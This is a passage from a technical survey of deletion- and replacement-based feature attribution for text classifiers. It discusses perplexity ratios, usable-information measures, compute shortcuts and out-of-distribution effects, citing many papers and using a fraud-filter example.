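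In a separate experiment on 20 documents of English fiction and 20 transcripts of English TED talks, Barenholtz deleted one earlier sentence at a time and measured the change in the target's perplexity. About 90% of sentences within 32 tokens of the target made it easier to predict, compared with 55–60% of those more than 500 tokens away. The five most influential sentences accounted for 30–51% of all the positive influence, mostly because they were close to the target. Among sentences at the same distance, position in a talk made no difference. In fiction, the first one or two sentences had slightly more influence than expected, perhaps because they introduce recurring characters.

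The 55–60% figure for distant sentences is weaker evidence than it seems, because deleting a sentence with no real influence could still raise the target's perplexity about half the time by chance. In another of Barenholtz's experiments, perplexity fell as he revealed more context even on sequences of random tokens, where earlier tokens carry no information about later ones. Some of the rise after a deletion may therefore come from the context being shorter. His main measurement corrects for this with the randomly ordered text, but the sentence deletions do not. An analyst could correct for it by also deleting irrelevant text of the same length.

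### Classifiers that compare text perplexities

For one kind of classifier, the perplexity of the text does determine the label. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) distinguishes discriminative classifiers, which estimate the probability of a label given the text, from generative ones, which model the text itself and reach a label through Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) × p(y′)

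Here p(x | y) is the probability of the text given the label, p(y) is how common the label is, and the sum covers all permitted labels. If the labels are equally common, the most probable label is the one that gives the text the lowest perplexity.

A language model can estimate p(x | y), the probability of the text given the label, if the label comes before the text. In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) compared the probability of "A three-hour cinema master class" after "It was great" with its probability after "It was terrible". This takes one run per label. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative or Discriminative?* that putting the label after the text needs only one run, but the model then no longer estimates p(x | y).

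For two labels a and b, taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + Σ log [p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, a) / p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, b)]

Each term in the last sum is a token's log-likelihood ratio. It is the token's exact contribution to the log-odds, so an analyst can highlight the text without deleting anything. Here is an invented example, again with one token per word and ignoring punctuation:

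| | Probability given "negative" | Probability given "positive" | Contribution to "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the label is | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| Lovely | 0.001 | 0.004 | −1.39 |
| room | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| cold | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.00 |
| soup | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Total log-odds | | | 1.61 |

Log-odds of 1.61 mean odds of five to one, so the probability of "negative" is 0.83. "Lovely" is the most surprising word given "negative", but "cold" affects the log-odds more, because only the ratio between a word's probabilities under the two labels matters. A rare word such as "theodolite" would contribute nothing if it were equally rare in good and bad reviews.

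The idea is much older than today's language models. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* used such a sum in 1994, treating words as independent, and *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* (2016) coloured words by their contributions. When words are independent, deleting a word changes the log-odds by exactly that word's term, so deletion and the ratios give the same scores.

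With a language model, a phrase's log-ratio can differ from the drop in log-odds when the phrase is deleted, because each ratio depends on the words before it. In the example, "soup" counts against the hotel only because it follows "cold". If "soup" on its own were equally likely under both labels, deleting "cold" would lower the log-odds by 3.41, not 3.00. Earlier phrases also get higher scores. If the review later complained about cold coffee, that complaint would probably score lower than the first, because one complaint makes another more likely under either label.

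In *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) apply the ratios to disputed authorship. They replace most content words with their part of speech to keep the topic from affecting the comparison. They then compare each token's probability under a model of the suspected author's grammar with its probability under 100 models built from other people's writing. A token's score is the average log ratio, and the document's score is the sum of its token scores. An examiner can therefore rank the sentences and colour the tokens that contributed most, which helps in court, where an expert has to show the basis for a conclusion.

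An exact breakdown does not necessarily predict what happens when parts of the input are removed. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) scores each image token by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the label. It tests these scores by removing the highest-scoring tokens first and measuring the average probability of the correct class, where lower is better. The ratios did much worse than LIME, a common method that hides many combinations of parts, with an average of 0.346 against 0.192. After further training that strengthened the link between image and label, the ratios did slightly better than LIME, with 0.605 against 0.614.

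The ratios are attractive because they need little compute. With five labels, they take five runs of the model however long the text is, while deleting each of 40 phrases in turn takes 41. But they explain only a classifier that decides by Bayes' rule. If a bank's fraud filter reads a message and then gives a label, running the same model with the label first creates a different classifier, which may rely on different words.

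In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained discriminative and generative models of the same design and size to recognise toxic online comments. The discriminative model was right 91.4% of the time overall but only 35.7% of the time on the group of comments it handled worst. The generative model was right 79.8% of the time overall and 61.4% on its worst group. The discriminative model probably did worse on its worst group because it relied more on shortcuts. An auditor wants an explanation to reveal those shortcuts, but the generative model's ratios could hide them.

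### Perplexity differences between paired sentences

In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) use text perplexity to check whether a model passes a language test for the expected reason. They use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". One prompt presents the first sentence as grammatical and the second as ungrammatical, and another prompt swaps the two sentences. The model is right if the correct prompt has the lower perplexity.

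This is close to a generative classifier, because each description comes before the sentence it describes. Prins and colleagues then measure how much of the difference comes from "herself" and "himself", which they call the pivotal tokens. They match every token with the same token in the other prompt and add up the absolute differences in perplexity. The plain proportion is the pivotal tokens' share of this total. For the normalised proportion, they keep the sign of each difference, average the pivotal tokens' shares, and subtract the median share of all tokens.

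They tested base versions of Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Mistral 0.3 (7 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on five tasks:

| Task | Pairs | Example of pivotal tokens | Highest normalised proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns (BLiMP) | 1,000 | herself, himself | about 50% |
| Living and non-living nouns (BLiMP) | 1,000 | waitresses, picture | about 50% |
| Stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 1,286 | poor, rich | about 50% |
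| Ambiguity (DUST) | 2,097 | tree, it, trees, them | 100% |
| One real word among nonsense words | 250 | day, oos | 50–60% |

The pivotal tokens consistently mattered more than other tokens. In the stereotype task, full stops also contributed in all four models. Accuracy and the plain proportion were not correlated, and models could be accurate on pronouns and ambiguity without the expected concentration on the pivotal tokens. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on other cues and that accuracy overstates their linguistic skill.

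The 50% figures are poor evidence for that, though it may be right. The shares add up to at most 100%, so two pivotal tokens cannot average more than 50% each. Going by the formula in the paper's appendix, the three main tasks with two pivotal tokens reached roughly their maximum, and DUST could reach 100% only on pairs with a single pivotal token.

The plain proportion adds the shares instead of averaging them, so it has no such ceiling. However, it uses absolute differences, which count every change in perplexity, including changes for words that have nothing to do with grammar. For example, "Katherine" is hard to predict in the first sentence of a prompt and easy to predict in the second, where the model can copy it, so swapping the sentences changes the word's perplexity in each.

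Prins and colleagues prefer raw perplexity to surprisal because it spikes sharply when a wrong word is very improbable, and a logarithm would flatten those spikes. But, as with labels, raw perplexity also magnifies small changes at very low probabilities. Suppose a pivotal token's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and another token's falls from 0.001 to 0.0009. The pivotal token accounts for 8% of the total difference in perplexity but 87% of the difference in surprisal. Prins and colleagues suspect that unstable probabilities for rare nonsense words inflated the total in that task. Signed log-likelihood ratios would be a better choice because they add up to the difference that decides whether the model is right, and most of the copying effects would cancel out.

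Prins and colleagues say they avoid feature attribution because its results can be unstable and misleading. They also worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. They name the important words before running the model, because someone who looks at a heat map first can usually find an explanation that fits it. An auditor can take the same precaution with removal scores if, before computing them, she writes down which phrases should account for a "fraud" label. This works only if she can name those phrases, and she may not always be able to. As Prins and colleagues acknowledge, a stereotype may depend on the meaning of a whole sentence, and then there may be no particular word that should account for the difference.

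## The case for deletion as a direct measurement

Prins and colleagues avoid feature attribution because its results can mislead. People who use deletion reply that a deletion score depends on very little theory. For example, deleting "gift card codes" from Dana's message lowers the probability of "fraud" from 0.92 to 0.31. Both probabilities are outputs of the model itself, so a critic can dispute only what the drop means.

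Most other methods explain a model's label indirectly. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour and reports the formula's weights. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes that no edit to a text could produce. A chatbot asked to explain its label writes new text, which may have little to do with how it chose the label.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines tokens as influencing a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. On that definition, deletion can hardly be wrong as a measure of influence. But the reader of a heat map wants to know what the label depended on in the original text, and the model may label the shortened text differently for reasons specific to that text. Still, the definition matches a question that people ask. A customer whose message was blocked by a filter may want to know whether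 it would have gone through without the words "gift card", and deleting those words answers that question.

### What anyone with access to the model can check

Deletion only requires submitting texts and reading the label's probability, so it works on a service whose weights are secret. Deletion can score any piece of text, from one word to a whole attachment, for any label on the list.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, point out that this also makes explanations harder to manipulate. A developer explaining its own model could choose removals that hide an embarrassing dependence. They suggest that a separate party choose the texts and run the model, using a large number of queries. A regulator could examine a bank's fraud filter this way, and the bank could repeat the runs if it disagreed with the result.

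To repeat them, the bank would need the same model version, instruction, list of labels, and rule for stray commas and spaces. Even then, the last decimals may differ because computers round. Liu and colleagues got slightly different scores for this reason from two calculations that should agree exactly. A bigger risk with a commercial service is that the vendor replaces the model between the two sets of runs, so an auditor should keep the raw probabilities as well as the scores.

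For services that return only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure how similar the new output is to the original. Rankings from one such measure, BERTScore, had a correlation with rankings from log-probabilities of 0.58 on news summaries and 0.47 on question answering. Measuring similarity is a usable fallback for long outputs but a poor one for a classifier, whose label either changes or stays the same.

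Their experiments also suggest that deleting one part at a time works well for the amount of compute it uses. They compared it with two methods that remove parts in combination, one of which uses roughly five to ten runs per part. To judge each method, they deleted the parts it ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the score of the original output fell. Across eight pairings of a model with a dataset, the fall for one-at-a-time deletion was always at least about 90% of the fall for the better of the other two methods.

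The same test compares deletion with asking the model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had two models summarise news articles and then rank the parts of each article by importance to the summary. The numbers below are areas under the curve of the fall, so higher is better.

| Model and news collection | Score used | Deletion | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 (8 billion parameters), XSUM | Log-probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
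| Granite 3.3, CNN/Daily Mail | Log-probability | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | Text similarity | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | Text similarity | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The small model was bad at this, while the large one tied with deletion on one of the two collections. Current models are much stronger than DeepSeek-V3 and might do better. The comparison also favours deletion, because it scores each ranking by deleting phrases.

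### Averaging a word's scores over a dataset

A single score explains a single label. To see what a classifier responds to in general, an analyst can average a word's scores over every text that contains it. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, take the *n* texts that have the correct label C and contain the word *t*, and compute

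score(t, C) = (1/n) × Σ [log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | x∖t)]

where y is the label C. Each term is the rise in the correct label's surprisal, in bits, when the word disappears. Unlike Li and colleagues' relative score, it involves no division by the original surprisal, so a few very confident predictions can't inflate it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the formula to BERT, an older language model that developers often train as a classifier. One dataset they used, CoLA, contains sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Another contains tweets that annotators marked as hate speech, offensive or neither.

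| Correct label | Words with the highest scores (bits) |
|---|---|
| Ungrammatical | book 2.74, is 2.66, was 2.31, of 2.31, to 1.97 |
| Grammatical | will 0.27, John 0.17, full stop 0.01, and −0.04, in −0.05 |
| Hate speech | five racist and homophobic slurs, 3.27 to 3.84 |
| Offensive | five racist, sexist and ableist slurs, 2.37 to 2.82 |
| Neither | lame 4.43, clothes 0.65, dog 0.62, cat 0.54 |

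A score of 3.84 bits means that removing the word typically cuts the label's probability to about a fourteenth, for example from 0.90 to 0.06.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude from the first row that auxiliary verbs and prepositions are the best indicators of an ungrammatical sentence. But "to" and "of" appear in most English texts, grammatical or not. In grammatical sentences both score −0.195, so removing them made the model very slightly more confident that the sentence was correct. More likely, the word is often the mistake itself. Deleting "to" from "He can to swim" removes the error, and with it the evidence for "ungrammatical". The low scores in the second row are consistent with a classifier that labels a sentence grammatical unless it detects an error, since no particular word would then make a sentence grammatical.

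"Lame" also looks out of place. Its score is almost seven times that of the next word for the same label, which could easily happen if the word occurs in only one or two of the harmless tweets. A list like this should show the number of texts beside each average.

In a third dataset, SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "Nobody" has an average score of 7.26 bits for contradiction, which means that deleting it lowers the probability of that label by a factor of about 150 on average. Earlier research had already found many of the other high-scoring words by counting which words occur with which label. Those counts involved no deletion, so the overlap is good evidence that the average scores reflect real patterns in the data.

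A high average score means that the model needed the word in texts with that label. It doesn't show that the word by itself makes the label more likely, which the analyst has to check by looking at the other labels. In SNLI, for example, "crying" averages 2.73 for implication and 2.94 for contradiction. If the second sentence is "A baby is crying", the model has to see "crying" to decide either way, but the answer depends on what the baby is doing in the first sentence.

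The tables can miss what a content moderator most needs to know, which is whether the classifier wrongly flags friendly messages. Variants of a racial slur that are common in African-American English, and often friendly, scored high for "offensive" rather than "hate speech". Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a sign that the annotations may be biased. But their average for "offensive" covers only tweets that annotators had marked as offensive. To check for wrongly flagged messages, an auditor should collect messages she considers harmless, delete the word from each, and record the change in the probability of "offensive".

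An average can't explain a single decision either. Suppose the word "urgent" appears in four fraudulent e-mails and scores 3.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 bits. The average is 1 bit, although the word mattered much in only one e-mail, perhaps because the other three also asked for gift card codes. For someone who wants to know why the classifier flagged the fourth e-mail, the relevant score is the word's score in that e-mail, which is zero.

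The averages are also specific to one model. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared how difficult each text was for several models, using a measure related to the word scores. The correlations between models were above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, so another classifier might well have a different list of words for "ungrammatical".

### Usable information and the fifty offensive words

The related measure extends the idea of removal to the whole text. Ethayarajh and colleagues train one model on the texts and their labels, and a second on the same labels with every text left empty. The second model can learn only how common each label is. For a text x with the correct label y, they compute

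pointwise usable information = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p₀(y)

where p comes from the first model and p₀ from the second. If the text raises the correct label's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, it contains 2 bits. The average over a dataset is its V-usable information, where V stands for the family of models, such as BERT. The word "usable" matters here. Encrypting the texts would destroy no information in the ordinary mathematical sense, but BERT could no longer use it.

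This is close to a deletion score for the entire text, but the baseline comes from a model trained on empty texts. This avoids running the classifier on an input that was absent from its training data.

For the tweets, the total was 0.724 bits per tweet. Ethayarajh and colleagues then removed everything except 50 potentially offensive words, which they had picked by hand after a quick look at the data. These words contained 0.490 bits, about two thirds of the total. They added 0.482 bits even when the model was also given the tweet's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), so hostile tone doesn't explain the result. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, repeated the test with another model, DistilGPT2, and a hand-picked set of offensive words. They found that the words contained 0.563 of 0.649 bits, or 87%.

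A classifier can therefore score well on this dataset by recognising a short list of words. It might then miss politely worded hate speech, and the dataset would hardly reveal this.

Keeping only certain words tests whether they are sufficient for a label, while deleting them tests whether they are necessary. Zhang and colleagues define words as sufficient if the rest of the text adds nothing to them, and necessary if the rest can't replace them. If a tweet contains a slur and a threat, each enough for the label "hate speech", the slur alone gives the model all the information it needs, but deleting it doesn't change the label because the threat remains. The result about 50 words concerns sufficiency, so it doesn't show that a classifier would fail without those words.

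The same approach works for properties that don't belong to any single word, such as word order. Shuffling the words in SNLI's sentences left 92% to 95% of the information BERT could use, depending on the label. Removing the first sentence of each pair left about half, although whether one sentence follows from another depends on both. Zhang and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a collection of Reddit comments that developers use to teach models which of two answers people prefer. The pairs contained 0.117 bits of information, and the difference in length alone accounted for 0.066. Deleting words one at a time would probably not have revealed this, because no single word makes an answer long.

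### Why "Chicago" predicts a fake review

A correct list of predictive words can still puzzle the reader. In one well-known collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" predicts that a review is fake, even though all the hotels are in Chicago.

In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) investigated why the word "Chicago" predicts deception in a collection of 800 genuine reviews and 800 invented by crowd workers. They trained logistic regression on the collection ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the reviews, and kept the 30 words that were among the strongest predictors every time. They identified these words from the regression weights rather than by deletion, but the two are closely related in a model this simple because removing a word mainly removes its own contribution to the log-odds.

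Their explanation for "Chicago" is that people who invent a review tend to write out the hotel's full name, including the city, as an advertisement would. Real guests mention the street, the river, the bathroom and the price they paid. In an earlier study that Qu and colleagues cite, "problems" predicted a positive review because satisfied customers write "no problems".

To test such explanations, they asked four language models to suggest what lay behind the 30 words, and got nine descriptions of how genuine and fake reviews differ. They then gave the models the descriptions without the words and asked them to spot the fakes. Accuracy rose by 2 to 4.5 percentage points, to 70% for the best model. A classifier trained on the Chicago reviews also did better on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles when it used the descriptions instead of single words.

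These gains suggest that the nine descriptions together contain something true about the reviews. They don't show that the explanation for "Chicago" is right, because Qu and colleagues added all nine at once. Deletion would test that explanation more directly. An analyst could delete "Chicago" only where it is part of a hotel's name, then only where it isn't, and compare the scores. If the scores were about the same, the classifier would be responding to the word wherever it appears, regardless of why fake reviews contain it.

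### What deletion costs

Short texts take little time to explain, because the runs don't depend on one another and can take place at the same time. But the computation grows quickly with length. A document twice as long, cut into phrases of the same size, takes about four times as much computation to explain, because it needs twice as many runs and each run takes twice as much computation.

Liu and colleagues tested several ways to reduce the computation needed to explain the answers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The speed-ups in the table follow from their formulas for a document of ten paragraphs with four sentences each.

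| Method | Speed-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the first run's stored values | 2 times (1.6 measured) | Same scores apart from rounding |
| Delete paragraphs first, then sentences from the best two | Almost 4 times | 0.97 correlation between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores |
| Use a model with 8 billion parameters instead | About 9 times | 0.94 correlation with the large model's scores |
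| Use a model with 1 billion parameters instead | 70 times | 0.88 correlation |
| Use the 8-billion model to pick ten sentences, then the large model on those | Almost 6 times | The ten included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores |

The small models only compute how probable the large model's answer is with and without each sentence, which seems to be much easier than writing an answer. Combining the methods made this calculation more than 300 times faster, so that it took a thirtieth of the computation needed to write the answer. The comparison is less favorable for a classifier, because producing a label takes hardly any computation.

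Accuracy here means agreement with the exact deletion scores. It shows that the shortcuts approximate deletion well, but it does not measure whether deletion itself is faithful. Liu and colleagues tested only question answering, where a few sentences usually contain the answer. A label that depends on the general tone of a document may be harder to approximate.

The faster methods are also less direct than deletion. A small model's scores measure the behavior of a different model. The small model should preferably come from the same family as the large one, since Liu and colleagues got somewhat worse results with Mistral than with a small Llama, but a company that rents a secret model has no smaller model from the same family to use. The large model rescores the ten chosen sentences in a text that contains only those ten. An auditor who wants direct measurements could instead delete each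 of the ten from the full document. By the same formulas, this is still almost three times as fast as deleting each of the 40 sentences in turn.

MExGen, the system that Monteiro Paes and colleagues built, scores every sentence, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. Every score still comes from the real model with the rest of the text in place. For an article of 30 sentences with five phrases each, deleting each phrase in turn needs 151 runs. Deleting each sentence, and then each phrase in the top three, needs 46. However, this search doesn't test phrases in the other 27 sentences, so it can miss repeated evidence there.

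Cohen-Wang and colleagues go furthest and train a system, AT2, to predict the effect of removals. Inside a language model, hundreds of components called attention heads each give weights to the earlier tokens, and the weights control how much information the component takes from each one. Researchers have often averaged these weights and presented the result as an explanation, which works for some models and fails badly for others. AT2 learns how far to rely on each head:

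score of a phrase = Σ (learned coefficient of a head × weight the head gives the phrase)

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs in total, hiding a random half of the tokens each time. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half as long as one ordinary run, and the scores are about as good as those from a method that needs at least 32 runs per text. Training on a general collection of instructions worked almost as well as training on the task. Compared with deleting each of 40 phrases, AT2 would save enough runs to make up for its training after about 1,600 texts of similar length.

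AT2 needs access to the model's internals, so a regulator who can only query the model can't use it. Because AT2 is trained by removing half the text at a time, its scores needn't match the effect of deleting one phrase from an otherwise complete message. The scores are also predictions, and may be wrong for an unusual text without anyone noticing. A bank could reasonably use AT2 to scan millions of messages for words that its fraud filter relies on too much, and use deletion for the few hundred decisions that customers contest.

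## The case for replacing words instead of deleting them

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020), Kim, Yi and colleagues describe a classifier that labelled the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun." positive with a probability of 0.979. When they blanked out the second comma, the probability fell to 0.890. The log-odds fell by 1.75, more than twice as much as when a probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so a heat map would show the comma as fairly strong evidence that the reviewer liked the film.

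A comma doesn't indicate whether a film is good. The classifier more likely reacted to the blank, because it was trained on complete sentences. Researchers call a text with such a gap an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data. The objection to removal scores is that they combine two effects in one number, the loss of the phrase's meaning and the model's reaction to a damaged text.

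*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the extreme example of a hypothetical sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece." changes the label, so almost every word looks important. The label for "It's a failure." is already negative and stays negative whichever word is deleted, so no word looks important.

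### What happens on damaged text

Damaging a text by deleting words can raise the probability of the model's answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. With only the word "did" left of the question, it still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

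The questions typically shrank to two or three words, and the sentences in SNLI to one or two. With only these words, people's score on questions about a paragraph fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on questions about a picture fell from 76% to 41%. They had hardly any preference between these shortened versions and randomly shortened ones of the same length.

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the models, so deletion scores can still be useful. In another example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named the practice grounds of both teams. Removing "Broncos" made the question unanswerable for a person but left the model's confidence unchanged. A score near zero for "Broncos" is therefore correct, and it reveals a fault in the model. Deletion scores become misleading when the fault appears only after several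 words are removed, because no single deletion reveals it.

Feng and colleagues also trained the models to be unsure about such remnants. For questions about a paragraph, the average remnant then grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. So the overconfidence came partly from how the models had been trained.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection to deleting words needs a better argument, because for any one trained model, the analyst's edit clearly caused the change in the output. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in that data, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random initial values of the model's weights.

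They give the example of a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. If the analyst replaces each word with a mask token, every score compares the label's probability given the word with its probability given a mask. The classifier's training examples included no labeled masks, so a second copy trained from a different random start could produce different scores. A developer can check for this by training a few copies and comparing their heat maps, but a customer of a commercial service can't.

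### What to put in the gap

The rule for filling the gap is the removal operator. Here are four of them applied to Harbecke and Alt's sentence, with invented probabilities:

| Removal operator | Text the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" | Log gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | It's a masterpiece. | 0.98 | – |
| Deletion | It's a. | 0.35 | 1.03 |
| Unknown-word token | It's a (unknown word). | 0.45 | 0.78 |
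| Neutral filler | It's a film. | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Sampled substitutes | It's a comedy, a classic, a failure… | 0.67 on average | 0.38 |

The score for "masterpiece" varies almost threefold, even with the same classifier. A neutral filler doesn't easily solve this, because few words are neutral in every context. "It's a film" sounds like faint praise, and "film" would make no sense in an insurance claim.

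Deletion is not quite the same as the classic form of occlusion, which comes from image recognition, where researchers covered part of a picture with a grey square. The text version, as Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, write it out, puts padding tokens where the phrase was. These are blanks that software normally uses to make texts equally long:

occlusion score = model's score for x − model's score for x with the phrase replaced by padding

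Replacing a phrase keeps the words after it in their positions, whereas deleting it moves them up. This difference matters for the comma example from Kim and colleagues, who replaced the comma with padding. Deleting it would have left an ordinary sentence, "It's also, clearly great fun.", so their example is strong evidence against padding but not against deletion.

Researchers disagree about whether replacing words with mask tokens avoids out-of-distribution effects. BERT was originally trained to predict masked words, so it has at least seen masks before. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses masks on large language models and describes them as free of out-of-distribution effects. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, object that masks become unfamiliar again once a developer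 fine-tunes BERT as a classifier, because the labelled texts contain none. The objection is stronger for models trained only to predict the next token, because most of them never saw a mask in training and the analyst has to choose another token to stand in for it.

Other methods require access to the model's internals. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the word in place but blocks the rest of the model from using information from it, so no positions change. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even replacing one token with another can produce an unfamiliar input. It instead adds a limited amount of noise to the numbers that represent a word and measures how much is needed to change the model's prediction.

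Hase and colleagues compared five operators on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on SNLI and ten on film reviews, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured the drop in accuracy. Every operator removed the same tokens, so the researchers attributed any difference to how unfamiliar the resulting text was. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. Deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa on film reviews, and replacing words with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than masks for BERT. Averaging over sampled substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

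That last result may not count against replacement, because accuracy can also fall when the substitutes change a review's meaning. With 80% of a review gone, a language model has to generate most of the text. If it happens to write "terrible", the result is a fluent sentence that deserves a different label. Low accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the substitutes were unusual inputs for the classifier.

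Changing the classifier worked better than the other remedies. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with most of its tokens removed and the same label. This improved accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between operators, but lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points. It's a good option for a company that builds its own classifier and knows in advance that it will have to explain it. A classifier already in use would have to be retrained, so the explanations would describe a different model.

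These experiments used small models trained on tidy sentences. Today's large language models have learned from text full of typing errors and dropped words, so a single deletion probably disturbs them less. An analyst can measure the disturbance as *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) does, by removing random parts of many inputs and checking whether the model's predictions shift overall. If random gaps make a fraud classifier predict "fraud" more often, every phrase in a fraudulent message will get too low a score.

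### Averaging over likely substitutes

If any single filler is arbitrary, an analyst can use many and weight each by how likely it is in that place. Let w be a possible substitute for phrase s, and q(w | x∖s) the probability that a separate language model gives it, considering the rest of the text. The score is

replacement gain = log p(y | x) − log Σ q(w | x∖s) × p(y | x∖s with w in the gap)

The sum is the label's expected probability for someone who knows the rest of the text but not the missing phrase. For "It's a masterpiece.", the invented numbers behind the last row of the table above are:

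| Substitute | Probability of the substitute | Probability of "positive" with it |
|---|---|---|
| comedy | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| classic | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| masterpiece | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| failure | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| disaster | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The weighted average is 0.67 and the gain is 0.38. Taking the logarithm for each substitute before averaging would instead give a gain of 0.92, mostly because of "failure" and "disaster".

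Kim and colleagues call their version input marginalization and score each word in log-odds. BERT supplies the substitutes, and trying every token in its vocabulary would take 30,522 runs for each word scored. Ignoring tokens with a probability below 1 in 100,000 reduced this to 791 runs per word, with a correlation of 0.9999 with the full calculation. A cut-off of 1 in 1,000 reduced it to 33, with a correlation of 0.993. At that cut-off, a 20-word review still needs about 660 runs, compared with 21 for deletion.

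Harbecke and Alt published the same idea in the same year under the name OLM, for occlusion and language modeling. They draw 100 substitutes per word from BERT and use the plain difference in probability. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", deleting "forced" had little effect because the rest is negative enough. With OLM, the word scored high. Some substitutes, such as "cold", left the review negative, but "warm", "beautiful" and "sweet" made the classifier almost certain that the review was positive. The 16 most frequent substitutes made up 43 of the 100 draws, and across those the average probability of "negative" was 0.55.

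The substitutes in the same example vary in quality. The most frequent was "familiar", giving "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending", and two of the draws were "yes". Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model sometimes writes text that is ungrammatical or makes no sense for the task.

The average correlation between OLM and deletion scores was 0.60 on pairs of sentences like those in SNLI, 0.52 on film reviews and only 0.25 on CoLA, where the classifier judges grammar. The low figure for CoLA makes sense, since deleting a word from a correct sentence often creates a mistake and a well-chosen substitute doesn't. The correlations show that the two methods disagree, but not which is right.

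Kim and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They replaced the highest-scoring words in each review, up to a fifth of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the label's probability. The area, where lower is better, was 0.497 with their method, 0.528 with padding and 0.517 with an unknown-word token. Words that human annotators considered neutral scored 0.053 on average with their method and 0.175 with padding, so their method largely solved the problem of the comma.

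A more worrying result is that a replacement score depends on the language model that suggests the substitutes as well as on the classifier. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, so that it suggested more suitable substitutes, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They see this as an improvement, and the new scores do look more sensible, but the classifier hadn't changed. An auditor who reports a replacement score therefore has to say which language model filled the gaps.

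More recent methods use the same idea with a simpler calculation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called ReAGent, which repeatedly replaces tokens with plausible alternatives and records the change in a quantity such as the log-probability of the next token.

### When the language model puts the word back

Pham and colleagues argue that a good language model makes these scores worse. When BERT filled the gap left by a single token, its first choice was the original token 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in SNLI and 65% in a collection of longer reading-comprehension texts. In those cases, it gave the token an average probability of more than 0.8. Some of its other suggestions were near-synonyms. In a review saying that a director "has given his tale a warm glow", BERT's suggestions for "given" were "given", "lent" and "gave", none of which would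 change a sentiment label.

The consequence follows from the formula. If the language model restores the original phrase with probability q, the expected probability of the label is at least q × p(y | x), and so

replacement gain ≤ log (1/q)

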